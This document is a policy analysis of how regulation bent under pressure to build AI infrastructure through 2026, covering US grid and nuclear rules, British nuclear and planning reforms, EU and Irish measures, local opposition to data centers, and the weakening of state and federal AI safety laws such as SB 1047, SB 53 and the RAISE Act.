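PJM then developed a plan under which large new customers would either bring their own new power supply or accept being cut off in a shortage. On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of the plan as an intrusion on the states' authority and as possibly discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). The commissioners wrote that federal law leaves retail electricity sales to the states (quoted in SEJ, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*,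 2026).

The decision removes a protection that households in the region might have had, but it isn't good evidence that urgency about AI is eroding safety, because FERC based it on a division of federal and state power that dates from 1935. Texas avoids the problem because its main grid is almost entirely within the state and mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction. In the PJM region, each state would have to write its own rule, and a state that acted alone might worry about losing data centers to its neighbors while still sharing the effects of a regional shortage.

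PJM also planned an emergency procurement of new capacity for September and October 2026, but FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM delayed it (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). According to the Troutman Energy Report, FERC opened a review of three issues, including how to divide the cost and how much collateral buyers should provide, but encouraged PJM to submit a new proposal instead.

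By November, the amount PJM needed had fallen sharply. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that, according to analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, the procurement could be as small as 630 megawatts, down from an original target of 6,800, after utilities lowered their forecasts for large loads. That would supply little more than one campus like the imagined one, compared with almost 14 under the original target. PJM did have a shortage in the 2027 auction by its own standard, but a drop this large is a good reason to require developers to put money down before utilities count their projects.

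On November 16, 2026, the major grid operators filed their proposals for connecting large loads. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM wants to study new power plants and large customers together in a single one-year review, while other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs. A joint review could show earlier whether there will be enough supply for a new data center, but it wouldn't by itself determine who loses power if the data center opens on time and the power plant is two years late.

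## Comparable changes in Britain and the European Union

Most of the American changes happened under one president, Donald Trump, who wanted more coal, gas and nuclear power for reasons besides AI. Britain is a useful comparison because it has a center-left government. Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced a review of nuclear regulation on February 6, 2025, more than three months before Trump signed his nuclear orders.

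### The British nuclear taskforce

Starmer gave the review to a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) made 47 recommendations after two public calls for evidence. Britain has not completed a reactor since 1995, and Fingleton calls it the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. He blames overlapping regulators, cautious companies and rules that reward paperwork over results.

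AI plays a small part in Fingleton's argument. He told Starmer that Britain could not be "an AI and technology superpower" without leading in advanced nuclear technology, and he noted that AI data centers might need at least six gigawatts by 2030. But he gives more attention to energy bills, climate change and nuclear submarines. The nuclear industry puts more weight on AI. The Nuclear Industry Association's *UK can only win global AI race with rapid nuclear rollout* warns that Britain will fall behind in AI unless it builds reactors faster.

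#### Radiation

The taskforce did not ask Britain to abandon the linear no-threshold model (LNT) or to raise its legal dose limits, which are 20 millisieverts a year for workers and 1 for the public. Fingleton objects instead to a much lower target that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British safety regulator, derived from LNT in two steps:

1. British policy treats a one-in-a-million chance of death per year as "broadly acceptable" for a member of the public.
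2. LNT puts the risk of fatal cancer at 5% per sievert, so a one-in-a-million risk corresponds to 0.02 millisieverts a year.

ONR inspectors don't press operators to reduce radiation doses below the target of 0.02 millisieverts a year, although the law still requires operators to do so if they reasonably can. Fingleton says companies treat the target as a requirement. He points out that an average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, and that one transatlantic flight adds 0.08, four times the annual target.

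Background radiation isn't a very good guide to how much extra risk a company may impose on its neighbors. British health officials recommend planning for no more than 0.3 millisieverts a year from a single new source. If the target rose to that level, the calculated risk would be 15 in a million. The government could defend that number, but it would be accepting more risk or assuming that the linear no-threshold (LNT) model exaggerates the risk.

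Fingleton's best evidence is that the ONR's targets became stricter in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, not because scientists had found radiation to be more dangerous. A company that cut its doses could therefore help bring about a tougher target. Critics of the NRC's plan to drop ALARA, however, think doses are low because regulators kept pushing companies to reduce them.

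#### Proportionality

British operators must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Fingleton reports that, in practice, the operator of a plant at the upper end of tolerable risk can refuse only when the cost reaches ten times the benefit. Such an operator would have to install a £9 million filter to prevent £1 million of harm. Fingleton wants a test of ordinary proportionality, under which the operator could probably refuse.

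That would be a real loosening of the rules, though some current precautions are hard to defend. The designers of one reactor added expensive filters that reduced the dose from its emissions by a ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If that is the limit for the public, then under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model the filters lower cancer risk by about five in a billion per year for someone who would otherwise have received the full dose they prevent.

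He also wants the government to tell regulators that any risk at or below the "broadly acceptable" level is low enough, unless there are compelling reasons to go further. This is close to what Adam Stein proposed in the United States.

#### Wildlife

Britain's Habitats Regulations, inherited from EU law, require developers to rule out harm to protected wildlife sites. The developer of Hinkley Point C, a nuclear plant under construction in Somerset, has spent £700 million on protecting fish. Its modeling suggests that the protective equipment will save one salmon about every 12 years and up to 528 twaite shad, a kind of herring, each year.

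Fingleton recommends letting nuclear developers pay a fixed sum for conservation elsewhere instead of studying the harm at their own site. He suggests £1 million an acre in the most protected areas. The developer of a 400-acre plant there would pay £400 million, which is less than Hinkley Point C spent on fish protection alone. The money might also do far more good. For example, removing one weir on the River Monnow cost £100,000 and reopened 160 kilometers of habitat.

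The weakness of this recommendation is that nobody would find out beforehand what the plant would destroy. A rare habitat may have no equivalent elsewhere. Conservation groups told the taskforce that avoiding damage should come first. The recommendation would waive more of the environmental study than the US permitting act, which still requires a review.

British and American courts have also moved in opposite directions. In *Finch*, a 2024 case about an oil well, the UK Supreme Court held that an environmental assessment must include the emissions from burning the oil. A year later, in *Seven County*, the US Supreme Court let agencies leave out indirect effects of this kind. Fingleton wants Parliament to reverse *Finch* for low-carbon projects, which would bring British law closer to American law.

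### What Britain has changed so far

The UK government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle but softened some of them. Its response, *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), keeps LNT and the legal dose limits and leaves the 0.02 target to an expert panel. The government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law rather than abolish the test. Instead of the fixed payment for wildlife, it plans to issue guidance that excludes speculative risks and make wider use of environmental delivery plans, under which developers pay into a conservation program for a particular species or habitat.

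Under one promised change, the ONR would get a legal objective to further economic growth, climate and national security goals. This raises the same worry as the American reforms. Fingleton, like the American reformers, wanted someone to weigh the wider benefits of nuclear power, but he thought the government should do it when it sets the acceptable level of risk. That would be less awkward than asking an inspector to consider growth while judging a cooling system.

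Most of the changes that have taken effect are to guidance and organization. The Office for Nuclear Regulation has revised its advice on writing safety cases and set up a group to coordinate regulators, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). It also held an eight-week public consultation on the principles its inspectors use, and the final version is due in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

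The larger changes need a Nuclear Regulation Bill. In June, the energy minister Michael Shanks was asked whether the government would carry out the two main wildlife recommendations in full. Shanks (2026) replied, in *Nuclear Power*, that it was taking forward all of the recommendations and still working on the bill. The UK Parliament's *Energy Independence Bill* (2026), introduced in November, is a separate bill whose long title covers radioactive waste but not reactor safety.

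Supporters of reform are impatient. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. The new definition of acceptable risk was more than 90 days late. The government's deadline for the whole program is the end of 2027.

Opponents say the British plan copies American policy. In *Regulations & Accidents* (2026), Sophie Bolt of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament calls it "disturbingly similar" to Trump's. The arguments for the two plans are similar, but so far Britain has kept its radiation dose limits and published its reasoning before acting.

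### AI Growth Zones and planning rules

AI is a much more prominent reason for changes to British planning rules. The UK government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) presents data centers as part of its effort to make Britain a global leader in AI. The zones are areas the government has chosen for large AI data centers. According to a ministerial statement published by Parallel Parliament (2025), developers there get priority for grid connections and can build their own high-voltage equipment, and some get cheaper electricity.

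Planning changes outside the zones may matter more. In early 2026 Parliament let ministers move data centers into the planning process for nationally significant infrastructure, such as power plants and railways. A minister then decides whether to approve the project, instead of the local council. The regulations set no minimum size, as Forsters' *Data centres formally brought into the NSIP regime* explains, so a minister has wide discretion over which data centers count as nationally significant. In Britain, the developer of the imagined 500-megawatt campus could use this route to avoid a hostile council.

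The government also wants to cut the average time for these decisions from 18 months to 12. It planned to consult on making data centers a "critical national priority," which would count in their favor, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. In June 2026 the technology minister Kanishka Narayan said the policy statement on data centers was still to come.

Britain's Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 removed the duty to consult the public before applying for permission for a major project and limited legal challenges, according to The Developer's *Government scraps public consultation on data centres and major infrastructure projects*. People can still comment after a developer applies, but by then the developer may have fixed the design and ordered equipment.

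AI Growth Zones have not clearly sped up planning yet. South Oxfordshire, where the government named the first zone in January 2025, granted one relevant planning permission that year, compared with five in 2024 and eight in 2023. Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* cautions against attributing the drop to the policy because it is so new.

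### The data center at Iver

The developer Greystoke wants to build a 90-megawatt data center on a former landfill near Iver, in protected countryside west of London. Buckinghamshire Council refused permission. In July 2025 Angela Rayner, then deputy prime minister, overruled the council, citing jobs and the shortage of other sites. She did not require an environmental impact assessment. Global Action Plan, one of the groups that later sued, says in *UK government admits it was wrong to approve data centre* that her decision letter had a single paragraph on the project's power use and environmental effects.

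Global Action Plan, an environmental charity, and Foxglove, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, challenged the approval in August 2025. In January 2026 the government conceded that it had made a "serious logical error." It had decided that the project needed no full assessment because certain measures would limit the harm, but the permission didn't require the developer to carry them out.

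The government agreed that the court should cancel the approval for the Woodlands data centre, but the developer, Greystoke, kept defending it, and the court let the case go ahead, according to the claimants' law firm, Leigh Day (2026). In April Greystoke accepted binding environmental conditions, according to *Government concedes Woodlands data centre case!* (2026) by Foxglove, which was on the winning side.

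Foxglove says that promises like these must now be legally binding for new data centers. *Government concedes Buckinghamshire data centre judicial review*, by the law firm Gowling WLG, is more cautious and calls the concession a "procedural capitulation" rather than a change of policy. Policy probably hasn't changed, since Foxglove is still asking the government to make full assessments mandatory. But a lawsuit about procedure turned vague promises into enforceable conditions, which is some evidence that procedure does more than cause delay.

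Under the new US permitting act, the approval would have stayed in force despite a similar flaw in a NEPA review, and the developer would have had less reason to accept conditions.

### The European Union's proposals

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed faster environmental assessments on December 10, 2025, as part of a package to simplify environmental rules. Authorities would have deadlines for the assessments, developers would deal with a single contact point, and one process could combine the studies that different EU laws require. Strategic projects, including data centers and AI gigafactories (very large data centers for developing AI), would get extra help, and some might avoid a full environmental impact assessment. EU limits on air and water pollution would still apply.

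The Commission has also promised a Cloud and AI Development Act to help at least triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. It said in April 2025 that data centers would get simpler permits if they used energy and water efficiently, a condition that the American order on data center permits does not include. Neither EU measure could change permits until the European Parliament and the member states' governments had approved it. In a separate package, the Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, the EU's main AI safety law.

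Some of what Fingleton wants for Britain already exists in EU countries. In Germany, wind farms that endanger birds can pay into a national species fund, and one 54-megawatt project pays €160,680 a year. An evaluation he cites found that Britain protected some common species more rigidly than EU members did under the same law. A change that looks like deregulation may therefore bring British rules closer to those of its neighbors. Britain's trade agreement with the EU bars Britain from weakening overall environmental protection in ways that affect trade or investment.

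### Ireland's conditions for data centers

Ireland, by contrast, has restricted new data centers. Data centers used 22% of its metered electricity in 2024, roughly five times the American share, and for several years the grid operator in effect stopped connecting new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 the energy regulator replaced that pause with conditions. A new data center must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match its demand. After a transition period, it must also cover at least 80% of its yearly use with new renewable power from Ireland.

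These rules protect other customers from shortages, much as the Texas law does. They may also encourage developers to build gas plants next to data centers, which would reduce some of the risk to the grid but add to air pollution. Still, they show that a country that wants data centers and already has many can make its rules stricter.

### How much the American government explains

| Change | Main stated reason | Legal route | Public consultation | What would loosen |
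|---|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear reform | Cost, energy security, climate, defense | Guidance, with a bill planned | Two calls for evidence, then more on details | How far operators must go below dose limits |
| British data center planning | AI and economic growth | Statute, regulations and policy | On policy, but no longer required before an application | Local control and early consultation |
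| EU assessments | Simplification and competitiveness | Proposed legislation | Call for evidence | Depth and length of studies |
| NRC radiation proposal | More nuclear power, with AI as one source of demand | Regulation | Two-month comment period | ALARA and several dose criteria |
| Energy Department reactor orders | Faster reactor tests | Internal orders | None before companies used them | ALARA, discharge and security rules |
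| US permitting act | Energy costs and infrastructure | Statute | Debate in Congress | Remedies in court |

The British review began before Trump's nuclear orders, so they can't have caused it. The reforms continued after Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister, and the regulators sent their plans for carrying them out to the new chancellor, John Healey. Both prime ministers are from the Labour Party, though, so the reforms have not yet been through a change of governing party.

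AI doesn't explain the nuclear reforms very well either. Britain and the United States already had expensive projects, few new reactors and regulators whom the industry considered too cautious, and AI gave them another reason to act. AI explains much more of the change in British planning rules, where the government names it as the purpose and gives data centers advantages that other buildings don't get.

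Nothing in the British or EU programs resembles the US Energy Department's secret rewriting of its reactor rules or the Justice Department's attempt to end a pollution lawsuit against an AI company. The current US administration's own approach explains these actions better than any general pressure to build AI infrastructure does.

This comparison covers too few governments to show what caused the changes, especially since most of them were included because they changed their rules. The table leaves out countries that faced the same pressure but kept their rules. A better test would compare many countries by how fast their data center demand grew, how badly their earlier projects had gone and what they did next.

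The cases also influence each other. Fingleton cites Trump's order on the NRC, and several American reactor companies want to build in Britain. *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September 2025 to share assessments of new reactors to avoid repeating work. If the NRC drops ALARA and approves a design with thinner shielding, British inspectors will have to decide how much of the NRC's assessment to accept. Britain's lower dose limit for workers would still apply, but American rules could affect British reactors before Parliament passes its own bill.

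## Opposition from voters, states and courts

A British minister can now take the decision on a large data center away from a hostile local council. American developers usually can't bypass the county board, and during 2026 many boards, governors and voters turned against them. If Just Security is right about a "deregulatory ratchet," officials will treat this opposition as the next obstacle to remove. But the opposition could also push governments to restore protections or add new ones.

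### How many people object

In August 2025, a poll for the energy news company Heatmap found people almost evenly split, with 43% in favor of a data center near their home and 42% against, according to Pluribus News. By the following spring, 71% were against, including 55% who were strongly against, according to Thubron's *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes*. Opposition reached 75% in August 2026, but Heatmap News put it at 71% again in November, so it may have stopped growing.

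The August poll reached 2,045 registered voters by texting them a link to an online questionnaire, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Its results describe registered voters, not all Americans, and people with strong views may be more likely to answer a text.

In a Pew Research Center survey of 10,548 adults between July 20 and August 9, 2026, 54% thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January (Kennedy, 2026, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*). The share who thought they harmed the quality of life nearby rose from 30% to 49%. Six in ten would be uncomfortable with a new data center in their area, including 54% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats (Pogorelec, 2026, *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative*). Twelve percent had never heard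 of data centers.

Gallup found that 71% of 1,000 adults surveyed opposed AI data centers near their homes, according to Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes*. In Gallup's polling, opposition to a local nuclear plant peaked at 63% in 2001, so a developer who adds a reactor to a data center might face opposition to both.

One poll, by the firm Milltown, had a very different result, with 38% in favor of a data center near their home and only 34% against, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). More than a quarter took neither side, and many of them might lean against if pressed to choose. But that can't fully explain the gap, because Gallup found 48% *strongly* opposed. Even in Milltown's poll, 49% wanted a temporary halt to construction and only 16% opposed one.

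Local officials are also skeptical. In a University of Michigan survey of the state's local governments, 65% said most of their board or council would oppose a large data center, and 7% said most would support one (CLOSUP's *Board/council support for new development of large-scale data center in jurisdiction*). Opposition was highest in townships (71%) and lower in cities (45%).

### What people object to

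When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in their own words, half mentioned strain on resources such as water, energy and farmland, Fortune (2026) reported. About 22% mentioned traffic and other effects on quality of life, a fifth higher utility bills, and 16% pollution, especially noise. Fewer were uneasy about AI itself. In a poll for the advocacy group Climate Power, voters comparing pairs of concerns chose utility costs 64% of the time (Climate Power's *POLLING MEMO*).

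Safety is a minor theme in these answers. Some people who mentioned pollution probably meant turbine exhaust, but none of the main categories concerns radiation limits, reactor licensing or environmental review. Most opponents seem to be reacting to the building and the electricity bill, and may not know that the government has loosened any rules.

What opponents complain about affects which restraints they are likely to get. A developer could answer complaints about electricity bills and water use by running its own gas turbines and recycling its cooling water, but the turbines might leave neighbors with worse air.

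Memphis is an exception. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) traces much of the national movement to Black-led groups there that challenged pollution from xAI's data center and the lack of public oversight. They wanted a say in whether a polluting plant gets built, as well as protection from its exhaust.

### How many projects opponents have stopped

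Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 106 data centers in the first half of 2026, with about $198 billion in planned investment. Liu and colleagues took the count from Data Center Watch, a monitor run by the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs.

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 of these projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter alone. If the counts are comparable, the second quarter added only 31. The real slowdown may be smaller, because a project that opponents delayed in both quarters might count only once. Meanwhile, Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups grew from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833.

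The dollar figure is easy to misread because it combines blocked and delayed projects, and the monitor's public summary defines neither term. A $10 billion project that waits three months for another hearing could add as much to the total as one the developer abandons. An earlier two-year count, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found that opponents had blocked $18 billion worth of projects and delayed $46 billion worth. If the split were the same in early 2026, the blocked projects would be worth about $56 billion.

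Companies have lost particular sites to opposition, but they are still building quickly. Spending on US data center buildings reached a record annual pace of $85 billion, up 73% in a year (Downing (2026), in *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*). Delays also have other causes. The research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the data centers due to open in 2026 would be late or might never open, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment (Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*).

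### The November 2026 elections

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Mahoney reports that 77% of voters across the measures rejected data center development. Liu and colleagues count more than 40 restrictions that passed, including at least 17 total bans. Several more towns will vote by early 2027.

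Citizens started more than half of the measures, presumably in places where many people were already angry, so the 77% isn't a national figure. Some measures may also have little legal effect, since the tracker behind Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) covers advisory questions as well as bans, size limits and zoning votes.

The races for governor may matter more. New Democratic governors in at least nine states, including Georgia, Texas and New Mexico, campaigned on pausing data centers or restricting them, for example by requiring renewable energy.

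Texas had already changed course under its Republican governor, Greg Abbott. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate, had called on Abbott to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet. On August 3, Abbott halted approvals until the state had audited every data center that wanted to connect to its grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*), but Hinojosa still won the election. Abbott said a surge in demand could make the grid less reliable (KSL, *Texas governor orders pause on new data center approvals pending audit*), which is a safety concern.

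About 300 large projects faced delays under Texas Governor Abbott's pause on data center approvals, but the pause didn't cover many others, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). A pause on grid connections also gives developers a reason to build gas plants that aren't connected to the grid. Abbott may have reduced that risk in September, when he extended the pause to environmental permits (Cobler, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, 2026).

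New York acted first when Governor Kathy Hochul paused state permits for the largest data centers on July 14. The pause will last up to a year while the state writes siting, energy and environmental standards (McGuireWoods, 2026). Legislators had already passed a one-year moratorium, but she issued an executive order instead (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). The pause will have a lasting effect only if the new standards are strict.

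Other governors vetoed restrictions on data centers. Maine's Janet Mills vetoed a statewide moratorium because it had no exemption for a data center planned on the site of a closed mill, according to Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria*. Vermont's Phil Scott vetoed a data center bill because he considered existing rules sufficient, and legislators failed to override the veto, ION Analytics reported.

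### What states and towns can still do

The December 2026 permitting law mainly changes federal reviews and leaves most state and local powers alone.

| Power | After the law |
|---|---|
| Local zoning and building approval | Unchanged |
| State and local moratoriums | Unchanged |
| State utility rules and tax breaks | Mostly unchanged |
| State water quality certification | Narrower |
| State power to delay interstate transmission lines | Weaker for certain lines |
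| Lawsuits over federal environmental reviews | Shorter deadline, weaker remedies |

The imagined 500-megawatt campus would still need the county board to rezone the farmland, and residents could vote for a ban where local law allows it. They would have less influence over a transmission line that crosses the next county to supply the campus. Mariel Nanasi, who leads a group fighting an Oracle project in New Mexico, told Liu and colleagues, "We still have the power to block many destructive projects."

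Towns have this power only as far as their state allows. In Hood County, Texas, a proposed ban failed after a state senator threatened legal action and argued that the county had no authority to impose it, according to News From The States. The new governors could therefore help local opponents more by confirming that counties may refuse data centers than by issuing another temporary pause.

### What companies have offered

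Amazon has stopped circulating nondisclosure agreements about planned projects. The concession is useful because neighbors like Krista Meredith in Ohio need early notice to object in time.

Jacob Hochard, an economist at the University of Wyoming, expects companies to offer more, such as paved roads, a school, a ballpark or hospital improvements. Residents may reasonably accept, but these benefits wouldn't reduce air pollution. A binding limit on turbine emissions would protect residents better, though judging by polls, fewer people will think to ask for one.

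Some developers are suing to overcome local resistance and have started to win, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*.

### Whether the ratchet has turned

By December 2026 the evidence for the ratchet was mixed.

| Resistance | What followed |
|---|---|
| Michigan and others challenged the order to keep the Campbell coal plant open | A court struck down the first order; challenges to later ones continued |
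| The NAACP sued over xAI's turbines | The Justice Department tried to end the suit; a judge refused |
| Agencies had made comment on environmental reviews optional | Congress required it again |
| Opponents used environmental lawsuits to delay projects | Congress limited the lawsuits |
| States used water certification to challenge projects | Congress narrowed the power |
| Residents objected to more data centers | New York and Texas paused approvals |

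The comment requirement is the clearest case of a government restoring something it had removed. But Congress restored it in a law that also made flawed reviews much harder to challenge, so residents can comment again, with much less power to make an agency take their comments into account.

The limits on lawsuits fit the ratchet best, because opponents were using the courts to slow projects and Congress made that harder. The fit is still imperfect, since the 150-day deadline was proposed before the AI orders.

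Courts resisted further loosening in the Campbell and xAI cases. The xAI ruling, which rests on Mississippi's air plan, suggests that state rules can keep a protection in place even when federal officials want an exception.

State pauses on new data centers stop construction but don't restore the limits that federal agencies have loosened. If New York refused every new data center for a year, a worker at an Energy Department test reactor in Idaho would still have lost the protection of the ALARA rule on radiation exposure. States can't restore that rule, because federal law preempts state law on radiation safety. Public opposition is weakest where the rules have changed most, because few people know about those rules and no county votes on them.

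The major permitting law that Congress passed a month after the elections didn't override local zoning, even though local refusal had become one of the industry's most visible obstacles. This is the best evidence against a general ratchet toward looser rules.

That could change. President Trump has accused communities that block data centers of choosing poverty, TechRadar reported. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) warns that without public support, opposition will significantly hinder the fight for American dominance in AI. It gives this as a reason to take public opinion seriously, but an official could use the same warning to argue for overriding local votes. Developers might also move to federal land, where local zoning generally has much less force. A federal law that overrode local zoning for data centers would be the strongest evidence yet for the ratchet,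 because it would remove the review that opponents have used most successfully.

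## AI safety rules under the same pressure

In December 2025, President Trump ordered his advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws. He told them to leave state rules on data centers in place, apart from general permitting reforms.

AI-specific safety rules are much newer than the rules on reactors or wetlands. In January 2025, the United States had one major federal order, a few state laws and some voluntary company policies. Much of the fighting since then has been over rules that legislators were still writing, so many of the rules that were weakened were only drafts.

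### Federal reporting and the White House accord

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months. It required companies training very large models (more than 10²⁶ calculations) to tell the government and share their safety test results. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, he signed a second order that described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation and leadership. Revoking Biden's order was enough to end the reporting requirement because the Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to make the reports routine but hadn't finished it.

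The government lost the right to information that Biden's order had given it. The order had never limited what a model could do. The government's AI testing center, which the Commerce Department renamed in June 2025, continued to examine models, but only if companies agreed.

In September 2026 Trump partly reversed course. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence," which uses Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). They agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, said the public needed confidence that the technology works as intended.

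The accord goes further than Biden's order, which didn't require audits, but the accord is voluntary. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

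The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, was meanwhile using a much older law that lets it act against unfair or deceptive practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). If a company promises to test every model for a certain danger and then skips the test, the broken promise might count as deception. That would give voluntary policies some legal force, but it would also give companies a reason to promise less.

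### Attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected, and a compromise to shorten the ban to five years fell apart. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

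The vote count makes the Senate look more united than it was. Ted Cruz, the Republican who had led the push for the moratorium, voted to remove it once he had lost. By November, Republicans were circulating similar language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but they failed to get it into that year's defense bill.

Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. His order of December 11, 2025, had the Justice Department set up a team of lawyers solely to challenge those laws. It also cut off some federal broadband money for any state whose AI laws were judged "onerous," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July the FTC sought comment on a policy statement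 that federal rules override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state AI laws.

EPIC is right that an executive order can't repeal a state law, but a state may change its law to avoid a lawsuit. Colorado's 2024 act required companies to guard against discrimination by AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to give people notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements."

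It's hard to know how much the lawsuits mattered, because Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original act in 2024 and legislators had already delayed it once. Still, Colorado is the best evidence that federal pressure can weaken a state AI law without a court ruling or a vote in Congress.

In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a compromise draft that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that, in return, states could not have made or enforced laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. A safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

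The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, included independent audits and incident reports. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the United States in the lead on AI (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The bill would also bar states from putting new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting.

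After Democrats won the House in November, their sponsor, Lori Trahan, called for "floor preemption," which would let stronger state laws stand. Suppose the federal law gave companies 15 days to report a serious incident and New York gave them three. New York's deadline would stay in force if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. A bill that strengthens protection in most of the country could therefore, depending on its wording, weaken it in the states that already have the strictest rules.

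### What California and New York cut

California's SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable damage. It would also have required developers to have a way to shut the model down and to get an outside audit every year.

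Companies had softened SB 1047 before Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic asked the legislature to remove the state's power to sue over weak precautions before any harm had occurred, and the sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, largely agreed. OpenAI still opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and that Congress should regulate such risks. Newsom instead justified his veto by arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security.

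Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began in early 2025 with little more than protection for whistleblowers and a plan for public computing power. In July he added safety disclosure requirements, after experts appointed by Newsom recommended more transparency. That version would also have required outside audits from 2030, but the legislature removed the audit requirement before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it in September 2025, saying California could protect the public and still help its AI industry grow.

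New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul, who later paused large data centers, signed it in December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban and most of the maximum fine. Hochul said she wanted the country's leading technology states to share a single benchmark.

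| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10% of the model's computing cost | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

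Both states gave up a substantive limit and kept procedural safeguards. The result is much weaker than the first drafts but still a gain over 2024, when neither state had any law on catastrophic risks from AI.

SB 53 also has more force than a disclosure law usually does. It requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, and California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, for example by releasing a model without the safeguards it said would come first. A developer can change its framework, but it has to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

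California's law took effect in January 2026, while New York can't enforce its law until January 2027. California's had an early test in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework called for. OpenAI said it had complied and that the group had misread the framework. The dispute shows a weakness in letting companies write the standard, because OpenAI itself wrote the ambiguous sentence that the two sides read differently.

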